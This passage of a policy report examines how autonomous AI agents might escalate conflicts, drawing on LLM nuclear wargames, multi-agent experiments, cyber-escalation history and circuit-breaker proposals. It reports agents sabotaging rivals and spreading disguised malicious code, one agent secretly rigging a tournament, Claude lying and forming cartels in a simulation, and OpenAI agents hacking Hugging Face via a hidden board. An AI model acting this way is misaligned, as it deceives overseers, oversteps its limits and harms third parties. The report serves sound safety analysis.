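The accident rule is artificial, but it shows that an error does more harm the further a crisis has already gone. An accidental jump of three steps from the first nuclear warning still led only to a threat, while the same jump from a campaign of tactical strikes led to the destruction of cities. Making accidents rarer would help, and so would keeping agents away from the most extreme actions that still count as limited.

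The outcome also depended on which models played each other. In a scenario about keeping allies' confidence, the game between Claude and Gemini reached 850 and ended in 16 turns, while the game between GPT-5.2 and Claude reached 575 and ended in 19. Two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns and never went above 125. These are single games, but an actor that had tested GPT-5.2 only against itself would have had no warning of the result against Claude.

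### Adding a third player

*Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026) used a much simpler game in which deadlines and the number of players can be studied separately. In each of up to ten rounds, players chose to attack or do nothing, and the first attack ended the game. The instructions ranked the outcomes from best to worst: attacking a peaceful rival, peace, attacking at the same time, and being attacked while doing nothing.

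Four models, GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini, each played 20 games of every version:

| Version | Games that ended in war | Wars with more than one attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Two players, unknown length | 65% | 52% |
| Three players, unknown length | 81% | 78% |
| Two players who knew there were ten rounds | 100% | 65% |
| Two players who could send messages | 43% | 21% |

Knowing the length of the game had the largest effect. In the last round, neither player has any future cooperation to protect, so both have a reason to attack. Each can foresee this in the ninth round, which gives both a reason to attack then, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Of the 80 wars, 60 began in the first round. Sonnet never attacked in the basic game but went to war every time it knew when the game would end.

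This supports the idea that a deadline can make models more aggressive even when their survival isn't threatened. But the deadline here ended the whole relationship, whereas a security update that closes a hacker's access ends only one opportunity. Two companies that trade with each other will still have to deal with the consequences afterward.

A third player could increase the number of wars simply by adding a possible attacker, but individual players in Chupilkin's games also became more aggressive. About 49% attacked in the two-player games and 62% in the three-player games. In half of the three-player wars, all three attacked at once.

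This is rare direct evidence that more holders can mean more conflict, though it covers no more than three holders. The game also omits much of what makes larger groups different. An attack hit every rival at once, so players never had to choose a target or deal with a rival they had not attacked. They had no allies, and bystanders could not intervene. And since attacking a peaceful rival gave a player the best outcome, some attacks may have been attempts to gain that outcome rather than to avoid being attacked first.

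### The same model in different tests

GPT-5.2 was also tested in two other studies of nuclear decisions, with very different results. In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) gave eight models 151 scenarios written by experts, 76 of them about escalation in a crisis. They varied which country the model was advising, asked each question five times with the options in random order, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the models recommended a nuclear threat or a nuclear strike in 8% to 23% of answers. No model, including GPT-5.2, recommended a strike in 2% or more of its answers.

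Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, found that GPT-5.2 launched nuclear weapons in 93% to 100% of runs. Launching had almost no downside in this game. The model advised the only country with nuclear weapons, its leaders expected it to win, and a launch guaranteed victory with no retaliation. The instructions did not mention civilians or ethics. Launching is the obvious solution for a model that treats the task as a puzzle, so this result provides little evidence of what GPT-5.2 would recommend against an enemy that could hit back.

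Touchent mainly studied the effect of language. Nine models each made the final move of a ten-round game in English, Japanese, French and Portuguese, 30 times in each of three situations. When the two countries were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 93% of English runs and 17% of Japanese ones. When its country was winning comfortably, it launched in 40% of English runs and no Japanese ones. Gemini Pro 3.1 also launched less often in Japanese when it was winning, but the five models that launched most readily in English did so in Japanese too.

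In the comfortable position, telling Sonnet to reason in English raised its launch rate from 40% to 93%. When it was given the same English prompt but told to reason in Japanese, the rate was 37%, so the language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the question. Touchent suggests that Japanese writing about nuclear weapons, which emphasizes victims, may have influenced the models. The experiment could not test this because nobody outside the companies can inspect the training data.

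Models often gave different recommendations when asked the same question more than once. Jensen and colleagues found that all five answers agreed for only 43% of the crisis prompts. For 24%, a model's answers included both nuclear and non-nuclear recommendations. Recommendations also varied by country. The average rate of nuclear threats and strikes was 31% when the models advised North Korea and 10% when they advised the United States, though some of that gap may reflect real differences in nuclear policy. Adding sentences that described a threat to the country's survival and raised the option of a nuclear strike had a smaller effect, of at most about eight percentage points.

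An occasional extreme answer matters more when many actors ask the same question. If a model recommends retaliation one time in ten and fifty actors consult it about the same alarm, about five of them will receive that advice. Each may have tested the model several times beforehand without seeing it recommend retaliation.

### How people compare

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared language models with human experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China near Taiwan. The nuclear results above include no human comparison. They divided 214 national security experts into 48 teams and had GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o simulate similar teams. Between the game's two moves, an American autonomous weapon misfired and killed members of a Chinese maritime militia.

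Of the 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did. The figure was 10 for GPT-4 and 9 for GPT-4o. In the first move, the models were more likely than the experts to recommend holding fire unless fired upon. After the accident, they seemed more likely to abandon restraint. When a team had begun with de-escalatory actions, the chance that it then turned aggressive was 65% for experts, 73% for GPT-4 and about 85% for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. The margins of error are wide, and GPT-4's result is compatible with no difference from the experts.

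The simulated teams also varied less than real ones. Their members rarely disagreed, and their choices did not detectably change when all of them were described as strict pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths. A government using such a game to prepare for an unusually reckless opponent might learn only how the model usually plays.

*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six newer models with groups of American graduate students. The simulations had five or six parties each and covered the Middle East, Taiwan, the Arctic and a wildfire in the United States. In the first round, the models matched the students' choices 25% to 54% of the time. In the second, agreement fell to between 16% and 33%, which is about what random choice would produce, since each decision offered three to six options.

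Both the models and the students chose more severe actions in the second round. A rise in severity during a simulation does not by itself show that models are unusually aggressive, because the scenario may push people in the same direction. The models mostly stressed stability and cooperation in their explanations, even as their actions became harsher. An actor that monitored only its agent's stated reasons could miss the change.

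In *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War*, an article for the British defence institute RUSI, Leo Keay argues that abstract games like those at King's College London offer limited insight into real escalation. He ran hundreds of simulations of more detailed wars, including one over Taiwan in 2030. Sides tended to turn to nuclear weapons when they were about to lose the conventional war, and they usually kept that use limited. Exercises with human players suggested the same threshold. However, Keay gives no rates, and he required the model to explicitly weigh escalation against restraint, which may have made it more cautious.

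### From taking turns to machine speed

In these games, each side waits for the other to move, however long a model takes to answer. The games can show what a model tends to do, but not what happens when one side can act several times before the other responds. In *AI as Strategist*, Mazarr (2026) tried to explore a faster contest by having Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini react to one another's strategic moves. He found that models could be drawn into spirals towards conflict even when they were aware of the risk. He expects AI strategists to trade dozens of moves a day and fears that leaders would become helpless observers.

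Mazarr calls his evidence anecdotal because it comes from a small number of scenarios and queries. The pace he describes, forty-eight moves a day or one every half hour, is also far slower than an exchange between software agents. An official would have time to read each move and telephone someone, though perhaps could not keep this up all week.

Turn-based games also cannot measure the branching ratio, which determines whether a cascade grows. Payne's players had to choose something on every turn, so each action got exactly one reply, however mild. On an open network, an agent can ignore a suspicious scan or answer it with ten actions against several holders. In Chupilkin's game, a player could do nothing, but the first attack ended play, so no chain of retaliation could form.

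The experiments cover few of the situations that could arise when many actors hold autonomous agents. The 2024 game had eight nations, but one model ran them all, and there was no two-nation version to compare it with, so the effect of the extra six is unknown. Payne used different models in the same game, but only two at a time. Developers have since released newer models, and GPT-5.2's results show that it is risky to assume a model will behave the same way in a different test, and riskier still to assume that its successor will.

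Fictional stakes could bias the results in either direction. Several models refused to answer when Touchent asked directly about using nuclear weapons, so the study presented the decision as a board game. A model might be more careful with real weapons, or it might fail to recognise that an unfamiliar situation was dangerous. Choosing "limited nuclear use" from a list also takes a single answer, whereas an agent attacking a port has to find a way in and run a series of commands. Experiments with agents sabotaging one another in a shared computer system reproduce that process more closely.

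## Conflict between software agents

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a study by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, contains the closest direct test of a fight between software agents. Anthropic modelled the test on behaviour it had already seen in real use.

### Three agents with incompatible orders

Three copies of the same model each received an order to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. The program ran on a machine that all three could reach, and none of them knew at first that the others existed. The researchers ran the test 120 times with each of several Claude models and watched each run for up to four hours.

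Each agent soon found that something kept undoing its work. The other agents were only following their own orders, but agents running on every model quickly assumed the interference was deliberate. They shut down one another's programs, disabled one another's accounts and released malicious code that copied itself. Some disguised that code as the work of another agent.

The escalation was inadvertent, because nobody had told the agents to fight and no malfunction started the conflict. One agent, running on the Mythos Preview model, considered removing the others' access to the machine. It noted that this might harm real colleagues, but weighed that risk against an endless contest that would leave the program unusable.

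Anthropic counted a run as settled by force if one agent locked the others out, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed on a way to stop. With Mythos 5, the most capable model in the test, 98% of runs ended in a truce. Most runs with two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, either ended by force or were among the dozens still unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours.

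Truces usually began when an agent recognised that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. It would then remove its malicious code and leave a note on the shared system that explained the problem, apologised and asked for a person to decide. The port's and the shipping company's agents had no shared place to leave such a note.

The 98% figure includes some runs that were violent at first. In several runs with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent locked out the others and only later restored their access and made peace. This did no harm in a test, but a port that loses its scheduling system for twenty minutes may have ships waiting outside the harbour, and its own agent may have retaliated long before the first agent makes peace. Anthropic concludes that more capable models do not necessarily coordinate better and can use force sooner.

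Some Mythos 5 agents settled the dispute with a tournament, agreeing to compare how well the program ran in each language and keep the best version. The agent assigned to Rust looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself not to be caught choosing them for that reason. Rust won, and the losing agents gave up the task their user had set them.

### What the experiment leaves out

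In a real dispute, the losing agents' owners might see that concession as disobedience. Nobody in the experiment wanted an agent to win at the others' expense, and a single person could have settled the matter by choosing a language. Two rival companies would have nobody to decide for both of them, and either could order its agent never to concede.

Training agents to withstand rivals may also make them more likely to start conflicts. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to do business tasks and resist hostile agents, Claude began to lie, threaten rivals, form illegal cartels and refuse refunds in Vending Bench Arena, a simulated contest between businesses. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left this training out of Opus 4.8.

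Every agent also faced copies of itself, and such tests can mislead, as GPT-5.2's results in Payne's nuclear games showed. Mythos 5 might not reach a truce with another company's agent, or even with Sonnet 4.6. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, notes that most safety testing still happens inside individual laboratories, and that no framework requires developers to test their agents against those of other developers.

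The program had no real users, so the experiment can't show how the agents would act if a mistake could close a port. They might be more careful, or they might use force earlier because waiting would do more harm.

There were always three agents, so it is unclear whether a truce becomes harder to reach with more of them. If each agent had a 99% chance of accepting a truce and decided independently, a group of three would all agree 97% of the time, and a group of fifty only about 61% of the time. However, copies of one model are unlikely to decide independently.

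### Copies that make the same choices

Anthropic found strong similarities between copies in several other experiments. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their first piece of work the same name. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by betraying the others but all lose if everyone does, the agents settled on the same strategy. They then all betrayed one another at the same moment.

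In the most damaging case, agents had to submit jobs to the queue of a system with limited capacity, and they had no other way to coordinate. They wrote programs that asked for a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

This may have been partly a cascade, with each agent asking more often because the others did, and partly a correlated failure. Anthropic's account does not separate the two. Either way, such a flood closely resembles a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately overwhelms a system with requests. If a dozen shipping companies' agents all tried to book a berth this way after a storm, the port's agent would have good reason to conclude that they were all attacking it.

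Anthropic expects agents to vary more in real use, where they will have different tasks, histories and developers, but still expects them to act much more alike than people would in the same situation.

In another experiment, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions using reports from four sources, one of which sometimes lied. The agent had no warning of this, but it could identify the liar by comparing reports. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, but the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to 62%. A gang trying to set the port against the shipping company would find it easier if the port and the company used agents running on the weaker models.

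In the other, groups of four agents had to choose between two options, such as two properties to buy. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, and each agent held some of the facts favouring the right one. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of other models. A single agent with all the facts was almost always right. These agents were on the same side, and opposing agents have even less reason to believe one another. A shipping company's agent that could explain its security check might therefore still fail to convince the port's agent.

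### Agents that learn to strike back

An agent can also become more aggressive by learning that aggression succeeds. SIPRI imagines two states that use AI agents to attack and defend computer networks. The attacking agent learns that more complex and aggressive attacks get through more defences. The defending agent learns to protect its network better through *active defence*, which means disrupting the attacker as well as blocking the attack. Unless people supervise the agents and limit escalation, each side's improvement gives the other a reason to go further, and the attacks could eventually cause harm outside the networks.

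The scenario depends on what the agents' training rewards. An agent rewarded only for entering systems or stopping intrusions has no incentive to consider the harm a wider conflict would cause. SIPRI offers no experimental evidence, but Claude's behaviour in Vending Bench Arena suggests that the scenario's central step is possible.

The idea of automatic active defence goes back at least to the American plan for MonsterMind. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (2024) describes a research prototype that tricks an attacking AI agent into compromising the machine it is running on.

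Striking back at an attacker can spread a conflict, while blocking the attack usually does not. If an agent strikes back at 60% of the attacks it detects, and each counterstrike hits one other holder with a similar agent, each attack leads to an average of 0.6 further attacks. This average is the branching ratio, and at 0.6 an incident ends after an average of 2.5 actions. If each attack instead comes through the machines of two unsuspecting companies with similar agents, and the agent strikes at both, the ratio rises to 1.2 and the incident can keep growing. A defence that is stable between two holders can therefore become unstable among many when attackers use other people's machines.

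US law used to bar most companies from attacking hackers' networks, though they could defend their own. The law firm Cooley's alert *New Federal Program Deputizes Private Companies to ‘Hack Back’* (2026) reports that President Trump signed a memorandum on 12 August 2026 directing the government to authorise vetted companies to carry out offensive operations. Under federal oversight, these companies may spy on and disrupt suspected foreign criminal hacking groups.

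*Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations* (Coker, 2026) reports warnings that the policy could lead to escalation and to attacks on the wrong party. The programme doesn't let companies retaliate whenever they like, and federal oversight should slow operations if officials have to approve them beforehand. But the programme adds lawful attackers to a network that already has many unlawful ones. A foreign government that discovers one of these companies inside a computer on its territory may not know, or care, whether the company was only after criminals.

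### The attacks of autumn 2026

Attackers have adopted autonomous agents faster than defenders have. *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had seen a marked rise in these attacks since September. The attackers use *agentic offensive frameworks*, software that lets a language model carry out the stages of a break-in. Security teams developed these tools to test their own defences, but attackers now combine them with cheap open-weight models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

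One framework, Artex, was reportedly behind an attack on the European Commission, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-sponsored groups use it. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), an alert from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, describes numerous incidents in federal, state and local government and in critical infrastructure. A spokesperson would not say how many federal agencies the attackers had breached (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*).

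The British and American agencies agree that the attacks are faster and more numerous but not new in kind. The attacks exploit familiar weaknesses, and the NCSC thinks ordinary good practice would have prevented nearly all of them. The frameworks are also noisy and therefore easy to detect, though future versions may not be. NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026) adds that AI is unlikely to change what hostile actors want. A gang that steals data for money will probably keep doing so, but against more victims.

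As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of agents belonging to different holders escalating against each other. The closest is Anthropic's remark that real use inspired its experiment, but the company does not say what happened or whether the agents belonged to different holders. One likely reason for the lack of reports is that few defenders have agents that could fight back. According to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC has warned that autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

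Futurescot describes the NCSC's vision of "blue" agents that detect and contain intrusions at machine speed, while "red" agents search the same organisation's systems for weaknesses. The FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks* (2026), a public notice of 5 December that uses "super intelligence" to mean AI, already recommends a simpler form of delegation. It advises organisations to set their systems to cancel stolen credentials and isolate affected machines automatically, then have staff review what happened.

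This is sensible advice against an attacker that moves faster than people, and it involves no counterattack. But containment can still provoke a response when someone else relies on the isolated machine, as with the port's lost cargo lists.

An agent can find it hard to recognise a harmless visitor, as two details in the FBI notice show. Attackers may label their traffic with words such as "authorized" or "security-scan", so an honest label on a routine check proves little. An internet address that an attacker used last month may also now belong to an innocent service. The FBI therefore advises organisations to investigate the addresses it lists before blocking them, which takes time.

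### Attacks that nobody ordered

In the best-documented real incidents involving groups of agents, the agents helped one another. Anderson describes a test of hacking skills in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for the test's answers. The agents shared techniques through a hidden message board, and at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were doing the same. OpenAI once cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. OpenAI had deliberately switched off its monitoring for these tests.

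In another test, run by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of a real open-source project to accept malicious code. Copies of the model in separate test runs also coordinated with one another through public code repositories.

Both incidents show how a fight between agents could begin, although neither was one. One holder's agents attacked an outsider without being ordered to. If Hugging Face had run a defence that struck back automatically, it could have identified the attacking machines correctly and still been wrong about OpenAI's intentions. The two companies could discuss the attack afterwards because no such defence had retaliated first.

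The Hugging Face case also suggests that agents don't reliably restrain one another. Anderson knows of no evidence that any of them tried to report or stop the attack, though he suspects the agents that found the message board were already inclined to cheat.

### Why cyberattacks have rarely led to force

States have attacked one another's computers for decades without going to war over it. In a 2019 study for the Cato Institute, Brandon Valeriano and Benjamin Jensen examined 272 documented cyber operations between rival states from 2000 to 2016. About a third of them, 89, drew a cyber reply within a year. Of those replies, 54 were minor, such as defacing a website, and few were more severe than the original attack.

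These figures suggest a rough branching ratio of 0.33, if each of the 89 operations drew a single reply. At that ratio, each operation led to about 0.5 further operations on average, counting replies to replies. Secret replies would raise the estimate, but it would take two unrecorded replies for every recorded one to bring the ratio close to 1. The estimate also leaves out replies by other means, such as sanctions and criminal charges.

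Of the 35 more serious replies on record, 25 were American counterattacks in response to repeated Russian and Chinese operations. American operators typically waited inside the rival's networks, gathered intelligence and then struck at a specific threat. These counterattacks did not produce the spiral that SIPRI fears, perhaps because people chose the targets and timing.

Cyberattacks can take the place of military force. After Turkey shot down a Russian jet in November 2015, Turkish banks and government websites suffered a wave of denial-of-service attacks, but Russia did not attack Turkey militarily. Similarly, after Iran shot down an American drone in 2019, the United States responded with a cyberattack instead of military force. Healey and Jervis (2020) call this effect "pressure release", because it gives leaders a way to act without killing anyone. They think it holds in periods of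 relative peace but may not hold in a serious crisis.

Experiments suggest the same. The Atlantic Council's *What Do We Know About Cyber Escalation?* (2019), also by Jensen and Valeriano, reports a crisis simulation with 1,000 adults from each of three countries, the United States, Russia and Israel. Participants advised one of two fictional nuclear powers in a territorial dispute. The researchers varied whether a cyberattack had started the crisis and whether participants could choose a cyber response. Even people with more aggressive attitudes tended to avoid a military response when they could choose a cyber one.

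The same paper describes Jacquelyn Schneider's analysis of war games held between 2011 and 2016, in which government officials used offensive cyber capabilities only after conventional strikes had begun. The officials feared that using them would increase the risk of nuclear escalation. *Frankly, the United States is under attack* (The Monkey Cage, 2018) reports a survey experiment with 800 people, in which 52% chose to de-escalate, 30% chose minor diplomatic or economic escalation and 18% chose more aggressive options.

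This may be partly because people judge a cyberattack less harshly than a bomb. According to *Responding to Uncertainty*, Kreps and Schneider found in 2019 that the public was less willing to support retaliation for a cyberattack than for a physical attack with the same effects. In a survey described in Atherton's *Ladder Theory Part II*, people generally preferred to answer a cyberattack with another cyberattack, but wanted a harsher response as the damage increased.

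Jensen and Valeriano did not think restraint was guaranteed, and warned in the Cato study that a new American policy of striking pre-emptively in rivals' networks could frighten those rivals into overreacting. *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield* (2020) argues that cyber capabilities differ enough from other weapons to create new ways for a crisis between the United States and China to become a conventional war. States also have trouble telling an intruder who is gathering intelligence from one who is preparing an attack, and confusing the two would matter most when both sides already expect a fight.

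### What speed and many attackers change

All of this evidence concerns decisions people made, usually over days or months. In two thirds of the cases that Valeriano and Jensen studied, the victim's government made no known cyber reply. An agent with standing orders to retaliate would not hold back in this way. If every operation drew one automatic reply, the branching ratio would rise from 0.33 to one, or higher if some replies hit several holders. This increase would occur at any agent speed, because it would come from removing the person who might have decided not to reply.

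Governments have ignored most provocations, and a holder could instead instruct its agent to do the same. An agent also has no voters demanding revenge and no reputation to defend. Governments' restraint is therefore a reason to doubt that cyber conflict must escalate, but it is not evidence about agents instructed to retaliate.

*Amplifiers and Dampeners of Cyber Escalation* (Healey and Singh, 2025) uses two ideas from control theory. *Gain* is the size of a response relative to the provocation, and *lag* is the delay before it. Healey and Singh argue that large gains and long lags are the most likely to turn a cyber conflict into a war. With a long lag, a state may be attacked in reply to something it did months ago that its leaders no longer remember as provocative.

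Faster replies could be easier to interpret, since a reply that arrives within a second is easy to connect to its cause. But this helps only if someone can interpret it, and two agents may respond to each other many times before their owners find out what happened.

Healey and Singh judge that conflict has grown steadily more intense inside computer networks but has not yet spread beyond them. This describes the past, and they doubt that anyone can predict whether the pattern will last. AI could reduce conflict by finding and repairing flaws before attackers use them, or intensify it by helping attackers. They also note that computers worldwide share the same weaknesses, so a single attack can damage thousands of organisations that had no part in the conflict.

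A larger number of attackers also weakens the historical evidence. Even if none of the 272 operations led to military force, in line with Valeriano and Jensen's conclusion, the true risk could still be about 1% per operation. That risk would produce about one military escalation every six years at the historical rate of 16 operations a year, but about 16 every year if there were 1,600 operations a year.

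This is close to a worst case. Most of the attacks that AI has made cheaper are crimes, and few would affect relations between states. The 272 operations were all serious enough to do so, and they often combined thousands of smaller incidents. But the calculation shows that a clean record over 17 years is much less reassuring if the number of serious operations rises a hundredfold.

The evidence also comes almost entirely from rival states. Healey and Singh attribute part of these states' restraint to fear of retaliation and to years of learning where the other side's limits lie. A criminal group new to using agents lacks that experience, and it may have little that a victim could retaliate against. If it attacked a hospital, a port or a ministry, several governments could still be trying to work out who was responsible while agents on the affected networks were already responding.

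## Ways to slow or stop an exchange among many holders

Most proposals for stopping an exchange between agents borrow from stock markets or Cold War diplomacy. They act on different parts of the problem, so a measure that addresses one of the three claims about flash war may not address the other two.

| Measure | What it changes | Claim it answers | Who has to take part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on an agent's powers | The harm from one error and the replies it provokes | Unchecked errors, cascades | One holder |
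| Human approval of serious actions | The time available to find a mistake | Unchecked errors | One holder |
| Automatic halts | The number of rounds before people step in | Cascades | One holder, though more is better |
| Hotlines and incident agreements | How a rival interprets an accident | Unchecked errors | Both sides, or a whole group |
| Backups, patches and dispersed systems | The loss from being struck first | Pressure to strike first | One holder |
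| Better attribution | The attacker's chance of escaping blame | Pressure to strike first, mistaken retaliation | Most holders |
| Negotiation between agents | Whether an exchange can end by agreement | Unchecked errors, cascades | Everyone in the exchange |

### Brakes that one holder can fit

The port could have stayed out of most of the nine-second exchange if its agent had been allowed to block traffic and isolate the port's own machines, but not to send commands to anyone else's. This rule has to be in the software that carries out the language model's decisions, so that a bad guess or a deceptive message cannot override it. Reid and colleagues recommend that organisations restrict an agent to a list of approved tools and connections. If an outsider supplies a web address, the agent should read it as text and not connect to it. Limits like these work however fast the agent is, and they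 are the only dependable way to prevent irreversible actions.

For agents that need to act on outsiders, Reid and colleagues suggest hard caps on how many actions an agent takes in a given time and on its total resource use. If the port's and the shipping company's agents had each waited a minute before replying, their exchange would have lasted about three minutes. A night-shift engineer might have seen the alert in that time, though perhaps not understood it. The right cap is hard to find because an agent with too low a cap can't stop a real intruder, while one with too high a cap can do the damage before reaching it.

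Human approval has a similar problem. Suppose an agent takes 40 actions a minute. If 1% of them need approval, a supervisor receives 24 requests an hour and can look into each one. If 10% need it, the supervisor receives 240, or one every 15 seconds, which is less time than reviewers reportedly spent on each target the Lavender system flagged in Gaza. An agent can also stay below the approval threshold by splitting a large action into many small ones, so the rule also needs a cap on the total.

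AI companies already use a kind of automatic halt. SIPRI describes monitors that call in a person when an agent crosses a set limit, but these mostly check for faults in a single company's agents. No single step by the port's agent would have looked outrageous, so a monitor would have to catch such an exchange by counting how often the agent and the same outsider had replied to each other, and halt the agent after, say, the third reply in a minute. The agent should then do nothing more. If it is instructed to use whatever it has left before stopping, the halt will make things worse, much as stop-loss orders did in Wang and Saxena's simulated market.

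### When it pays to pause alone

Once a fight has begun, a holder may do better to pause than to keep attacking. It still risks the largest loss in the first-strike game if its rival carries on, and the delegation game showed why it may refuse to fit a brake at all. With the original figures, a holder loses 60 if both sides keep attacking. If it pauses and the rival's agent was only replying, that agent has nothing left to reply to, so the exchange ends and the holder loses nothing more. If it pauses and the rival is attacking deliberately, it loses 100. Pausing is therefore better as long as the chance of a deliberate attack is below 60%. Backups that limit the loss to 65 raise that threshold to about 92%.

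A rival that knows a holder will pause can attack, wait for the pause and attack again. The holder can limit this danger by pausing only its actions against outsiders while its agent keeps blocking attacks and repairing damage. The holder can also refuse to pause a second time if the attacks continue.

When there are many holders, a pause by a few can protect the rest. In the earlier example of 52 holders, whose agents each had a 2% chance of reacting, the branching ratio was just above one. If ten of those holders switch their agents to blocking only, those agents can still be attacked but no longer pass attacks on. The ratio among the other 42 holders falls to 0.82, and an incident ends after an average of between five and six actions.

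Universal agreement is therefore less important than it seems, although it matters a great deal who refuses. Suppose five criminal gangs each run an agent that has a 30% chance of reacting to any action by another gang's agent. Their branching ratio is 1.2, so they can keep a cascade going even if every other holder stops.

### A common halt

If every holder had to stop at the same moment, nobody could exploit a pause. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law has outlined a circuit breaker for war that would work this way. Governments would agree on an "escalation metric" that combined signs such as a growing number of combatants, new fronts and a wider variety of weapons. A treaty would require every military AI system to contain the breaker. If the metric rose too fast, the systems would pause or scale back their attacks but continue surveillance so that commanders could see what was happening.

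The Center concedes that nobody controls a battlefield the way a financial exchange controls its market. Each side's weapons would have to measure escalation and disable themselves, partly on evidence that the enemy could fake. The Center cites the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which enforces the international ban on chemical weapons, as a precedent. But a software circuit breaker would be harder to verify than stocks of shells and chemicals, because a government could delete it an hour after inspectors left.

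Open networks have many operators and no central exchange. Reid and colleagues note that no single operator can halt a failure that spreads through shared services, such as libraries of models and providers of digital identity. Some of the necessary practices already exist. Maintainers of software libraries withdraw faulty releases, and emergency response teams coordinate during cyberattacks. But no standards body has brought the operators together to plan a joint halt. An operator that triggered one might also have no legal protection against claims from customers whose business it interrupted.

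### China's four-day circuit breaker

China's experience in January 2016 suggests that a halt can backfire even when one authority has full power to enforce it. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, had fallen 45% in three months the previous summer. Regulators responded with a rule that would stop the whole market for 15 minutes if the index moved 5% from its previous close, and end trading for the day if it moved 7%.

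Jian, Zhu and colleagues report in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers* that the index reached the 5% threshold at 1:12 p.m. on 4 January, the first trading day under the rule. Trading resumed 15 minutes later, and by 1:33 the index was down 7% and the market closed. On 7 January the first halt came at 9:42 a.m., 12 minutes after the opening, and the second at 9:58, about a minute after trading resumed. The regulators suspended the rule the next day. The market had lost more than 10% of its value in the four days the rule was in force.

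Economists call the suspected cause the *magnet effect*. An investor who needs to sell a large holding normally spreads the sales over the day to get a better price. If a halt seems close, the investor sells everything at once for fear of being unable to sell later. When many investors do this, their sales push the price to the threshold and trigger the halt.

Jian and colleagues looked for this effect in second-by-second records of futures contracts on the index. As the index fell towards a threshold, the chance of a sudden price jump rose significantly, and so did the demand for immediate trades, while the supply of standing offers stayed about the same. They found no such link in a period without the rule, although the index moved far enough then to have triggered a halt. But neither the chance of an ordinary price fall nor general volatility rose near the threshold.

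Other studies mostly reached similar conclusions. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models a market in which volatility rises steeply as a halt approaches, and finds support for this in trading data. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Kim, Suardi and Zhao) concludes that the two days of halts failed to steady the market and made prices take longer to reflect what investors knew.

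By contrast, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) found that trading in individual Chinese shares from 2000 to 2011 calmed down as a share's price neared its limit. The difference may be that a limit on one share leaves investors free to sell others, whereas the 2016 rule could stop them from selling any of their shares. Two days of halts can't prove that the rule caused the rush, and the market might have fallen as far without it. But on 7 January the market reopened for only about a minute, which fits the magnet effect well, because every seller knew that a further fall of two percentage points would end trading for the day.

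### Announced thresholds in a crisis

The same thing could happen with attacks. Suppose fifty holders agree that their agents will all stop if the number of attacks in an hour reaches 100. After 50 minutes there have been 80, and ten holders each plan three more attacks, one an hour. At that pace, they would add at most ten before the hour ended, keeping the total below 100. If they all rush to make their three attacks before a halt, the total reaches 110, and the agreement has caused at least 20 attacks to happen sooner than planned.

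In the first-strike game, an expected halt lowers the threshold for striking, as the expiry date of a stolen password does, because an intruder who waits may lose access. If a government promises to cut its networks off from abroad after the tenth attack, every intruder with hidden access faces the same deadline, and after the ninth attack they all know that one more will trigger the cutoff.

Investors in China rushed to sell because they feared being stuck with falling shares. A holder of agents would similarly fear being stuck with an intruder in its network, so a halt should leave its agents free to remove intruders and restore systems. This also protects holders if a gang deliberately sets off the halt with a burst of low-effort attacks. China's thresholds were so close together that investors took the first halt as a warning to sell before the second. This is a reason to set thresholds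 further apart and to avoid a final halt that lasts much longer than the one before it.

The trigger could also be made harder to race towards. *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* shows in a mathematical model that the magnet effect is weaker when a halt depends on volatility instead of a fixed price. A halt for agents could similarly depend on how fast they reply to each other. Keeping the threshold secret would also prevent a race, but a rival holder that did not expect a halt might mistake the sudden silence for an attack, as the port's agent did when the cargo lists stopped.

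### What governments have agreed

A hotline is too slow to interrupt a nine-second exchange, but it can keep a second one from starting if someone has stopped the agents first. Fifty holders would need 1,225 lines to connect every pair, or 50 lines to a shared desk if they all trusted whoever ran it.

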